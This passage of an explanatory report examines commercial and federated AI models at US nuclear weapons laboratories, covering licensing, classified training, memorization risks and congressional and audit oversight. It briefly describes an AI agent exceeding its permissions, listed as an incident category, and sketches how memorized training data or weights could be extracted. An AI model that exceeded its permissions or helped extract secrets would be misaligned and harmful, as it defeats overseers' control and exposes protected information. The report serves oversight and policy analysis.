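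In June 2026, the government similarly directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Associated Press. Had the directive stayed in force, it could have affected the civilian national laboratories, which also employ many foreign scientists.

### What OpenAI's cleared researchers can do

OpenAI has promised a selective review of nuclear security uses, but it is unclear whether the company can refuse a use. It also offers "consultations on AI safety" from cleared researchers, which sound like advice only.

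OpenAI has not said how many cleared researchers it has or whether any hold a Q clearance. A Top Secret clearance from the Pentagon does not automatically give access to Restricted Data at an Energy Department laboratory. A reviewer without that access could judge a general description, such as "studying plutonium aging", but not the calculation itself.

The reviewers also cannot monitor the model from OpenAI's offices, so they depend on what the laboratory tells them. If they objected to a use, OpenAI could complain to NNSA, refuse to supply a newer model, or try to end the license. Each would take time, and the installed copy would keep working.

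The Pentagon agreement appears to give OpenAI a larger role. Outlook Business reports that it provides for cleared engineers to work alongside the government and involves the company's safety researchers in oversight. The published terms do not specify how many people will take part or give the company a right to stop a particular project.

### What they can take back

Cleared staff may not take secrets back to the company, and their duty to protect those secrets lasts for life. An authorized laboratory reviewer has to check notes before staff take them out. Even a bug report can be sensitive, because an engineer who tells colleagues that the model keeps getting one kind of implosion wrong may reveal what the laboratory is working on.

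Laboratory staff could pass on useful lessons by, for example, reproducing the error in an unclassified physics problem and sending that to the company. NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic signs for recognizing worrying nuclear conversations without sharing the secrets behind them.

What researchers remember is harder to control. Someone who has learned which of a model's suggestions about warheads were correct could later favor that kind of answer while training the next model, perhaps unintentionally. A simple precaution would be to keep people who work with weapons data away from nuclear subjects in the company's own training and evaluation for a few years. The laboratories and OpenAI have not said whether they have such a rule.

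Federal purchasing rules recognize several conflicts of interest that apply here. A company may use inside information to win later contracts, write requirements that favor its own products, or judge its own work. An OpenAI researcher who advises Los Alamos on the safety of an OpenAI model is judging the company's own work. Even an honest researcher may find it awkward to recommend a competitor's model or no model at all.

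The Army faced a related problem in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers. One was Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who visited Los Alamos two months later for the launch on Venado. The Army said the executives would not work on projects from which their companies could profit. There is no evidence that Weil's commission was connected to the laboratory. The case shows that the government sometimes wants one person to hold both company and government roles, and that it can set recusal rules publicly.

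### Terms that would answer the open questions

The laboratory could publish much of the license without revealing anything about warheads. OpenAI has already described the main terms of its Pentagon agreement, which covers classified work. The most useful clauses would cover:

- **Copies:** the machines the license covers, and whether it extends to backups and to Mission.
- **Changes:** whether the laboratory may train the model further or alter its refusals, and who owns the result.
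- **Updates:** how often the company must offer a newer model, and whether the laboratory may refuse it.
- **Inspection:** whether government researchers may study the weights and publish unclassified findings.
- **Logs:** who reads the record of users' questions, and whether the company receives even a summary of errors and misuse.
- **Review of uses:** who conducts it, how many of the reviewers have Q clearances, and whether OpenAI can block a project.
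- **Theft:** how quickly each side must tell the other that it may have lost the weights.
- **Termination:** whether the laboratory may keep running the model, and who confirms that staff have destroyed the copies.
- **Conflicts:** which jobs cleared employees may not do at the company, and for how long.

Some security details would have to stay secret, such as where the laboratory stores its backups. The three weapons laboratories have already put rules for moving weights between them into a single memorandum for a joint training project, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. The review clause would be the most informative to publish, because it would show whether OpenAI's promise gives the company a veto or only a chance to advise.

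## Whether models should be trained on nuclear weapons data

OpenAI trained the model that runs on Venado before the model reached Los Alamos, so its weights should hold no warhead data. If a laboratory trained the model further on its own archives, the weights would hold both government secrets and the company's technology, and the two could not be separated. Supporters of this training argue that a model can't answer questions about material it wasn't trained on. The main argument against it is that nobody knows how to train a model on secrets and then control which users can learn them.

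### What commercial models lack

Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia leads a project in which the three weapons laboratories train a model together. He told Sandia Lab News that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions about NNSA's work because they lack access to the specialized data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, said the agency would need to be able to train models on classified datasets and keep retraining them. The project is meant to shorten nuclear weapons modernization, which takes more than a decade (Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*).

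Commercial models almost certainly lack this knowledge. The laboratories have not published a test of commercial models on weapons questions, so it is harder to judge how much that matters. A model might answer badly because it lacks a fact, such as the recipe for a discontinued glue, or because it miscalculates, as the best models did in the fusion test by Los Alamos and Nvidia. Training on secret documents would supply the recipe but probably wouldn't improve the calculations much.

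### Lookup, further training and a new model

The least invasive method is to give the model documents to read without training it on them. Software divides an archive into passages, finds those closest in meaning to a user's question, and adds them to the question before the model answers. Nothing from the documents stays in the model's weights, though the laboratory has to protect the saved conversation. The software can also check which files a user may open, as Los Alamos's Terrier chatbot does. Brian Raymond, who runs a company called Unstructured, recommends this method for that reason in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* He has a commercial interest in the method, but he is right about the access control.

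During fine-tuning, the model predicts each next word in the documents, and the computer adjusts the model's weights slightly after each error. The finished model can answer without having the documents at hand, because some of their content is now spread across the billions of numbers that make up its weights.

Training a new model on classified text alone is not practical because there is too little of it. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) puts Sandia's first set of laboratory text at about 150 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. A laboratory that started from scratch would also need public text, and would spend most of its computing repeating training already done for models it could download.

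| | Lookup | Fine-tuning | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the weights | None | Adjusts existing weights | Creates all of them |
| Where the secrets end up | Archive and saved conversations | Archive and, in part, the weights | Archive and, in part, the weights |
| Access control | For each file and user | For the whole model | For the whole model |
| Removing one document | Delete it from the archive | Go back to an earlier copy and train again | Start over |

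Carlson, who works at Sandia, thinks lookup is not enough because the laboratories can't easily share their archives with one another. A scientist at Livermore can't search Sandia files that Livermore is not allowed to hold. The project's goal, in his words, is to "share the model without sharing the data".

### The laboratories' shared prototype

The weapons laboratories built a prototype in 2025, led by Sandia and funded by NNSA's simulation program. They named it Chandler, after an Arizona city that represents a midpoint between the three sites. They started from openly downloadable models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 series, so no company had to hand over private weights.

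The three laboratories use federated learning, in which several sites train one model and exchange weights but not data. Each laboratory trains its own copy on its own documents with Torchtitan, free software from Meta. NVFlare, a free program from Nvidia, collects the weights from the three copies, averages them and sends the average back for the next round. The laboratories' computing executives first had to sign a memorandum of understanding on managing the data and transferring the weights.

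Suppose that after one round a particular weight stands at 2.0 at Sandia, 2.4 at Livermore and 1.6 at Los Alamos, and that the three hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data. The usual method counts each value in proportion to its laboratory's data:

(0.5 × 2.0) + (0.3 × 2.4) + (0.2 × 1.6) = 1.0 + 0.72 + 0.32 = 2.04

All three laboratories then start the next round from 2.04. The software does the same for every other weight, and the largest Llama model in the project has 70 billion weights. One copy of that model takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to Carlson, and the computer that does the averaging has to handle several copies.

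To test the method, the team used about two billion tokens of scientific papers that had appeared online since January 2024. Llama 3's training data ends in December 2023, so the papers were new to it. The team divided the papers into three roughly equal parts and trained on them for two passes, with eight rounds of averaging in the shared runs.

| Weights in the model | All the papers, one site | A third of the papers, one site | Three sites together |
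|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion, on many more chips | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished in August 2026 |

Without delays, three sites training in parallel would take about as long as one site training on a third of the papers. Exchanging weights and waiting for one another added four hours for the smallest model and 13 hours for the next smallest. Some of the added time was spent in the queue for a busy supercomputer. The software also requires the sites to stay in constant contact, which Carlson says is a cause of failed runs.

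The runs show that the laboratories can train one model across computers with different chips, since Sandia's Hops uses Nvidia processors and Livermore's machines use AMD's. Carlson lists two computers at Sandia and one at Livermore, so these tests may have used a second Sandia machine in place of one at Los Alamos.

The results so far don't show that the shared model performs well. The team trained it on public papers so that it could be compared with a model trained in a single place, but Carlson gives only training times, not accuracy scores. He reports that reinforcement learning, with another language model grading the answers, improved performance at a much higher cost, but he gives no figures for this either. The team has also trained on real laboratory documents, but neither account of the project establishes whether any were classified.

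Sandia Lab News describes the prototype as proof that the laboratories can share a model while protecting their data. So far, the laboratories protect the data only by leaving the documents where they are. According to the same account, making sure the model does not memorize them is a task for future research.

### What a trained model can give away

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly, and it printed some of these passages. Models are more likely to memorize text that occurs often, and the key dimensions of a warhead probably recur in hundreds of reports.

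Sandia's stated goal is a model that understands the data without replicating them. This goal makes sense for a long report whose lesson matters more than its exact wording. But the secret in a weapons report is often a single fact, such as how much plutonium a pit contains, and a model that has learned the fact can reveal it without copying the report's wording.

Exchanging weights can also leak information between the laboratories. The computer that averages them receives each laboratory's weights separately. If two laboratories shared their weights with each other, they could calculate the third's from the average, which in the example above is (2.04 − 1.0 − 0.72) / 0.2 = 1.6. Researchers have sometimes reconstructed training examples from the changes in a site's weights, although this is much harder when each round covers a large amount of text.

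One defense is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. In the version that protects whole participants, any outcome is at most *e*^*ε* times as likely with one participant's data as without it (about 1.1 times at *ε* = 0.1), apart from a small allowance for failure. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that applying the strictest participant's privacy requirements to everyone can make a model much less accurate, and its researchers have developed a way to group participants by how much privacy they need.

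Grouping would not help the weapons laboratories much. A company training on data from a million phones can hide any one phone's contribution and still learn from the rest. But there are only three weapons laboratories, and a model that would be almost the same without Livermore's data has learned almost nothing from that data.

A model can also combine facts that are harmless separately. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written using interviews and public sources. According to Princeton CITP, the government argued that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another", and a judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on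 the argument.

A laboratory that trained a model only on unclassified reports could face the same problem. Reviewers would have to work out what the whole collection reveals, which is much harder than checking each report. A trained model could combine everything in its training data for anyone who asks, while a lookup system lets a scientist combine only the files that he or she is allowed to open.

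Training a model on classified data also weakens the need-to-know rule. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department used one such model, people could get information from it above their clearance (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). The problem would remain in the weapons laboratories even if everyone held a Q clearance, since a specialist in detonators has no automatic right to information about pits. Carlson's plan to share a model instead of the data might let Livermore staff learn from the model what they are not allowed to read in Sandia's files. The laboratories have not explained how they would prevent this.

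A laboratory could keep one general model and train a small set of add-on weights for each restricted subject, which software would load only for authorized users. Training a separate model for each group of users would be impractical, because ten restricted subjects would have 1,023 possible combinations of access. The laboratory would have to test whether add-ons for several subjects work well together.

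Laboratories could measure memorization by planting invented facts in the training data, such as 1,000 fictional parts with random six-digit serial numbers. A model has one chance in a million of guessing such a number, so a correct answer would almost certainly come from memorization. Since the parts don't exist, the laboratories could probably publish the result.

### Why the trained weights would be secret

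The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for data in an unusual form. In Princeton CITP's analysis, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson think that openly published weights could be "born secret" if someone could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. They leave open whether this would apply to the whole model or only to the weights that carry the secret. They suggest that only the model's answers might count as secret if a company kept the weights private and could block dangerous answers.

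Zhang and Henderson discuss public models. The case is stronger for a model that a laboratory has deliberately trained on Restricted Data, because its training data is known to include secrets. Separating the secret weights from the rest isn't feasible with current methods, since each fact affects many weights and each weight reflects many facts. A reviewer can't read the weights, as one could read a report, and certify that they contain no secrets. A laboratory would probably have to take the cautious course and treat the entire file as Restricted Data.

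The company could not then get the file back, whatever rights it had kept over the original weights. Blocking dangerous answers would not solve this, because anyone with the weights can remove the block. If the company tried to recover the file anyway, the Attorney General could seek an injunction, which the act allows against anyone about to violate it.

The same reasoning applies to surrogate models, which the laboratories have long trained on their own simulations. Carlson's team is adapting its federated method to train large surrogates for the Genesis Mission. Surrogates predict physical quantities such as pressure and temperature instead of writing sentences, so an employee could not simply ask one for a secret, but a surrogate trained on warhead simulations would still contain information about warheads.

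Secrecy makes it expensive to keep a trained model up to date. When a better base model comes out, the laboratory can't send its trained weights to the developer for an upgrade, so it has to bring in the new model and repeat the training on its own machines. This explains why Hammond talks about retraining. If the model looked up the data instead of being trained on it, the laboratory could connect the new model to the same archive.

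### What the government has proposed

In the winter of 2025–26 the Energy Department asked industry for ideas on open and secret data. Its Office of Science asked how to prepare scientific data from all the national laboratories for AI models (Department of Energy, 2025). NNSA says its own request covered classified AI development, data preparation, improving models and forms of partnership.

NNSA's request for information came closer to training on secrets. HigherGov, a site that lists government contracts, summarizes its questions, which include how to combine general-purpose AI with specialized models "using NNSA's data" and how to remove identifying details from sensitive data. This could mean training a commercial model on warhead data. It could equally mean leaving that model unchanged and letting it call a separate laboratory model, so that only government-owned weights would contain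 the secrets. The request is not binding, and NNSA has not published the answers.

Brandon Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that the Genesis Mission would use the government's "unique classified datasets", including for warhead design. He didn't say whether the mission would train companies' models on them.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centers approved for secret work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

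Engadget suggested that OpenAI and xAI were the likely partners in the plan to train models on classified data. The accounts of the plan mention surveillance reports and battlefield assessments but not nuclear weapons data, and training on nuclear weapons data would need the Energy Department's agreement. The accounts rely on one unnamed official, and neither outlet reported that training on classified data had begun.

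By contrast, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, for everyday work that is sensitive but unclassified, keeps users' data in a separate environment and does not train on them (Fortune (2026)).

### Whether the companies would get the secrets

Heidy Khlaaf doubts that Claude has any nuclear secrets, and she also objects to giving such secrets to AI companies. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that OpenAI's work with the national laboratories would require the government to give OpenAI nuclear secrets, either as training data or in users' questions. They maintain that AI companies lack the expertise to recognize nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that existing safeguards and export controls are inadequate for AI models. They also expect a trained model to retain representations of its data, so an attacker might extract secrets just by questioning it.

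Much of Guerra and Khlaaf's argument concerns civilian reactors. Microsoft's proposals for using AI in reactor licensing call for "real-time and project specific data", which they fear would collect in models on the companies' cloud systems. Some of what a reactor designer knows would help a weapons program, and a civilian project has fewer protections than Los Alamos. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* adds that moving sensitive data among organizations with uneven security gives attackers more places to attack.

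The objection is weaker for Venado, because its isolation would keep training data from OpenAI, as it already does with scientists' questions. Supporters can also argue that any company engineer who helped would need a clearance, and that the trained copy should stay with the government permanently.

Private companies have also held nuclear secrets for decades, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. But these contractors accept federal inspection, staff clearances and limits on what leaves the site. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies most strongly to an AI company holding Restricted Data on its own systems without the same obligations, an arrangement nobody has publicly proposed for warhead data.

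These replies address the company's access better than they address the other risks. A government-only copy on an isolated machine could still reveal information to a cleared employee who has no need to know it. Anyone who stole the copy would also get the secrets.

### Arrangements each side could accept

Both sides could probably accept lookup on a classified network more easily than any other arrangement. The company learns nothing, the archive's access rules stay in place, and the laboratory can replace the model whenever it likes. Khlaaf would presumably still object, on separate grounds, that the answers are unreliable. Supporters of training would have to give up Carlson's hope of sharing knowledge between laboratories that can't share files.

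Critics who worry mainly about the companies could also accept having laboratory staff train an open model further on government machines. The weapons laboratories already work this way. Nvidia and others helped reduce the memory the federated software needs, which they could do without seeing laboratory documents. To protect need-to-know, the laboratories could restrict the model to people authorized to see everything it was trained on, or train it only on documents that all its users may see.

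Training a company's best model on warhead data would be harder to agree on. The company would have to permanently give up a copy of valuable weights, and might want its engineers present. Critics could reasonably insist that laboratory staff run the training and that the company receive only unclassified lessons, as when NNSA gave Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs for its classifier. A laboratory has little reason to accept these difficulties unless the company's model, after training, clearly outperforms both an open model with the same training and the company's own model when it looks up the data instead of being trained on it.

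Carlson's team could begin that comparison with the public papers it has already used. It would put the same questions to a model without further training, a model that can look up the papers, and a model trained further on them. Nothing in the results would be secret.

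## Who can check what the models do in classified programs

Carlson's team could publish a comparison based on public papers, but outsiders cannot repeat scientists' work on Venado. Only people with clearances and a legal right to look can check how the weapons laboratories use AI there. Several bodies have that right, but none appears to have published a review of the use of a commercial model in warhead work.

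### Who has the right to look

| Body | Powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Set NNSA's budget, question officials, require reports | Staff need Q clearances, and members have to know what to ask |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Examines records and visits sites for Congress | Mostly works on what Congress requests |
| Energy Department's inspector general | Audits and investigates the department and its contractors | Shrinking staff |
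| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Reviews safety at weapons sites; the Energy Secretary must answer its recommendations | The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves |
| Laboratories' own reviewers | See the actual calculations | Work for the laboratories they review |

Congress is in the strongest position to check what the models do because it controls the money. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists five hearings on NNSA's budget request between April 15 and May 13, 2026. Members asked about plutonium pits, warhead development, Iran and nuclear testing. The report does not list AI among the topics, though members may have raised it briefly or in closed briefings.

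Facts can still come out in congressional hearings. In October 2025 David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programs, discussed the agency's use of AI in warhead modernization in Senate testimony that The Washington Times (2025) called "little-noticed". That December the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Genesis Mission, with Darío Gil as the witness. According to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025), the hearing was also meant to examine the department's civilian programs. Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, warned about funding cuts in her remarks, AIP reported.

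Congress has also written one rule specifically for NNSA's AI work. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* (text from AGORA) limits the agency's AI funding to its nuclear security missions. Other agencies may use the laboratories for AI research if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with those missions. The section does not require NNSA to report on its compliance, so a committee would have to ask for that information.

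The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would restrict the NNSA administrator's travel money until the agency delivers an overdue report on uranium enrichment. Congressional committees could use the same method to get a report on AI.

GAO's auditors can get into the laboratories. For a 2026 review of NNSA's scientific facilities, they visited Los Alamos and Sandia and interviewed contractors and officials, according to ExecutiveGov. The Senate had requested the review, and GAO mentioned AI in it only as one of the technologies that might change NNSA's priorities. Apparently nobody has asked GAO to review AI in the weapons program.

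The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, could examine an AI system that scheduled work in the Los Alamos plutonium building, because a mistake there might expose workers or people nearby to radiation. The board could not review a warhead design that a model had helped produce. It is unusually open because it publishes its staff's regular reports from the sites.

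The laboratories' own reviewers see the most of what the models do. The law requires each director to have a team of experts challenge the laboratory's annual assessment of its warheads, and Livermore and Los Alamos also check each other's work. This rivalry is a safeguard, but it would be weaker if designers at one laboratory and reviewers at the other both relied on the model on Venado.

### What auditors have found about AI

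The Department of Energy's inspector general does not appear to have published an audit devoted to AI in 2025 or 2026. Its most recent one, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (December 2024), covered the department's intelligence office, not its warhead programs. Congress had set 13 requirements for bringing AI into intelligence work, and the department had met one, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*. *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence* (Smith, 2024) explains that the Director of National Intelligence had defined only one of the requirements, and that the department said it could not act on the others without guidance. The auditors recommended attention to funding, AI training for officials and a procedure for reporting to Congress.

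Two later documents come closest to an audit of AI. The DOE Office of Inspector General said in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), an annual list of the department's biggest problems, that the department should set up a "comprehensive governance framework" for AI. The department answered that it was developing a strategy and compliance plan. The inspector general also found cybersecurity weaknesses that would affect AI. Some contractors were following outdated requirements, and some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer.

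The accounting firm KPMG then audited how the department manages its information technology. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarizes the findings, which included outdated contract terms and an incomplete inventory of information systems. The department accepted all 11 recommendations. A department without a full list of its computer systems will have trouble listing all the AI running on them, though KPMG was not examining AI.

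The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audits Fiscal Year 2026 Work Plan* (2025) includes reviews of the W80-4 warhead and of stockpile testing, and audits of costs at all three weapons laboratories. It does not name an AI project, though the office can add one. Auditors examining the W80-4 could ask whether the warhead's engineers use language models and how they check the answers.

The office may not have enough qualified staff to check this work. It shrank from 355 employees in fiscal year 2025 to 272 in 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Inspector General FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes 237, a cut of one third in two years. The same request lists the department's expanding AI program as a focus for oversight. NNSA, by contrast, asked for 29 percent more money. In November 2023 the office warned that stockpile stewardship would not get proper oversight without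 more funding (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2023). The office still issued 27 audit and inspection reports in the six months to March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). But an audit of AI in warhead work would need people with Q clearances who understand both language models and weapons codes, and such people are scarce.

NNSA can also be slow to act on advice it accepts. GAO asked the agency to document how its weapons programs decide which of their technologies are critical. NNSA agreed and aimed to finish by October 2025, then by January 2026. In March it still had not finished, and it cited changing Pentagon requirements and furloughs during a government shutdown.

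### Where the federal AI rules stop

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, those that significantly affect people's rights or safety, they must also test the system before deployment, assess its effects and provide human oversight. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the department has compiled inventories since 2021. Its offices use a checklist to report their own high-impact uses, and the chief AI officer can waive the requirements or end a use that does not meet them. A board of federal employees, which must meet at least once a year, oversees this process. Laboratory staff may advise the board but not vote.

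This system relies heavily on self-reporting, and it does not apply to Venado. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, which sets these requirements, excludes AI used as a component of a national security system. The 2020 executive order that started the inventories has a similar exemption. By law, a national security system includes any system that the government protects at all times with procedures for classified information, so neither the public inventory nor the risk rules cover the classified network or the models on it. Both would cover Livermore's use of Claude on ordinary office computers.

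As a result, these rules don't require a laboratory to test a chatbot before using it to help design a warhead, although an agency would have to test one before letting it help decide who gets disability benefits. The laboratories have other rules for weapons software, classified computers and the certification of warheads, but those weren't written with language models in mind, and the public can't see how the laboratories apply them to AI.

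The Biden administration tried to fill part of the gap in October 2024 with a separate framework for AI in national security systems. It told agencies to give the national security adviser, but not the public, a yearly list of their high-impact uses. It is unclear how much of the framework the Trump administration still applies. The 2026 defense act also calls for testing standards for public models in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Those provisions seem to concern intelligence agencies, so they might cover the department's intelligence office but not its warhead designers.

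### Two kinds of secrecy in one records request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold nuclear secrets and companies' confidential business information. Together, these exemptions can remove nearly everything of interest. For example, a company can call its prices confidential, and a reviewer may find that a government scientist's judgment of a model reveals something about a warhead.

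If someone requests OpenAI's license for Venado under the Freedom of Information Act, the Department of Energy first has to decide whether it holds the license at all. Under standard clauses in the laboratories' contracts, the operators own many purchasing records, which the act may not cover. If the license does count as a federal record, reviewers remove passages that describe classified work, and OpenAI can object to the release of its terms. Wrongly disclosing a trade secret is a crime, and officials seldom face a penalty for withholding too much, so the cautious choice is to redact. The department's AI plan cites this criminal law and lists further protections for data from joint research agreements and small-business grants.

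Congress could make the problem worse while trying to improve oversight. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would let NNSA make "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most purchasing rules. From March 2028 the agency would have to tell the defense committees how many it had made, with whom, for what purpose and for how much. That report would be useful if NNSA bought AI this way. But a law that the bill would extend to NNSA shields companies' proposals and confidential technical information from public records requests for five years.

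The Intercept, a news organization, had to sue to see the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reported in September 2026 that the lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information between the Pentagon and the company, which the original announcements had not explained. The pages included a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

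So a lawsuit can force the release of contract terms even for classified work. But the suit required a legal organization's help, and these agreements did not involve the Energy Department's rules on Restricted Data or a private laboratory operator's records. A request about Venado would probably take longer and yield less.

### The unpublished framework for testing models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called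 the process "productive", but outsiders could not check that description. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. In August, members of Congress had criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

The framework covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not their nuclear knowledge, but it raises the same difficulty as NNSA's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, would involve federally funded research centers such as MITRE's, which have cleared staff and take no money from the developers. This would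 let a second group check the tests without making them public.

The weapons laboratories are federally funded research centers, so they already have the financial independence from AI companies that Liu wants. But they are not independent of NNSA, and they would be checking models they chose to install. An outside center with Q-cleared staff would be a better judge of the models on Venado.

### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

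Supporters of secrecy have a strong case. A published list of a model's mistakes would show a foreign weapons laboratory where American results might be wrong. Knowing the exact model would help an attacker look for inputs that make it misbehave. A list of uses, a staff count and a purchase date might each look harmless but together reveal a new program. Officials who are unsure also have good reason to wait, because they can publish information later but cannot make it secret again.

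They can also argue that secrecy from the public does not prevent oversight, because cleared auditors and elected members of Congress can check the programs on the public's behalf. This is the stronger part of the argument in principle, but it is weaker in practice because oversight works only if the people with access use it. So far, the public record shows budget hearings that did not focus on AI and an audit plan that does not mention it.

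Critics answer that outsiders cannot test official claims of benefit or safety. The government chooses what to reveal, and successes are more likely to come out than failures. NNSA displayed Aires Tide in Washington but has not released the data behind its reported speed and cost. Officials are not legally allowed to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but the public cannot tell when they do.

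Most of the information critics need is about how the laboratories manage AI, and the department has released comparable facts about other parts of the nuclear program. Publishing test questions or detailed results would go too far, but few critics ask for that.

### What the department could release

| Information | What could be public | Precedent in the nuclear program | What would stay secret |
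|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Price, duration, limits on use, who may inspect the model | NNSA publishes its contracts with the companies that run the laboratories | Security arrangements |
| Model versions | Developer, model and date, perhaps after a delay | Los Alamos named o3 in 2025, and NNSA names its supercomputers | Changes made for weapons work |
| Categories of use | Shares for coding, document search, simulation and design | NNSA's public stockpile plan describes work by program and keeps details in a classified annex | Individual projects |
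| Evaluation summaries | Who tested the model, how, and whether it passed | JASON's 2006 study of plutonium aging had an unclassified summary | Questions, answers and specific weaknesses |
| Incident counts | Number and general type per year | In 1981 the Pentagon published short accounts of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons | Affected systems and unrepaired flaws |

Contract terms are the easiest to release. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30. If the government can publish those figures for the buildings where it makes warhead parts, it can presumably publish the price of a software license. The terms on OpenAI's weights are harder to release only because the company might object.

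The precedent for publishing categories of use is less exact. NNSA describes its warhead programs publicly, but it does not seem to publish how much computer time each receives. Publishing the share of computer time used by each broad category, a year late, would carry little risk. Even a broad category could reveal something about a small, new project, but NNSA could include that project in a larger category.

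There are several good precedents for evaluation summaries. The inspector general had to withhold the KPMG audit because it contained sensitive information, but published a summary of the findings and the department's response. NNSA also publishes yearly summaries of how well its contractors performed. The department's budget request lists the status of open recommendations from GAO and the inspector general (Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*), so the public could follow whether the department acted on any recommendations they made about AI.

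Incident counts would need the most care, because officials first have to define an incident. Useful categories would include a wrong answer that reached a design review, an agent that exceeded its permissions, and a user who obtained information without a need to know it. The count is also hard to interpret without the number of uses, since ten errors in 1,000 reviewed scripts is a much worse record than ten in 100,000. A laboratory that reports no incidents may not be looking for them.

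The Senate's 2027 defense bill could also be a model for reporting AI incidents to Congress. It would require NNSA to brief Congress every quarter on drones flying near nuclear weapons sites. The committee could ask NNSA to include AI incidents in those briefings, and NNSA could then publish the yearly total.
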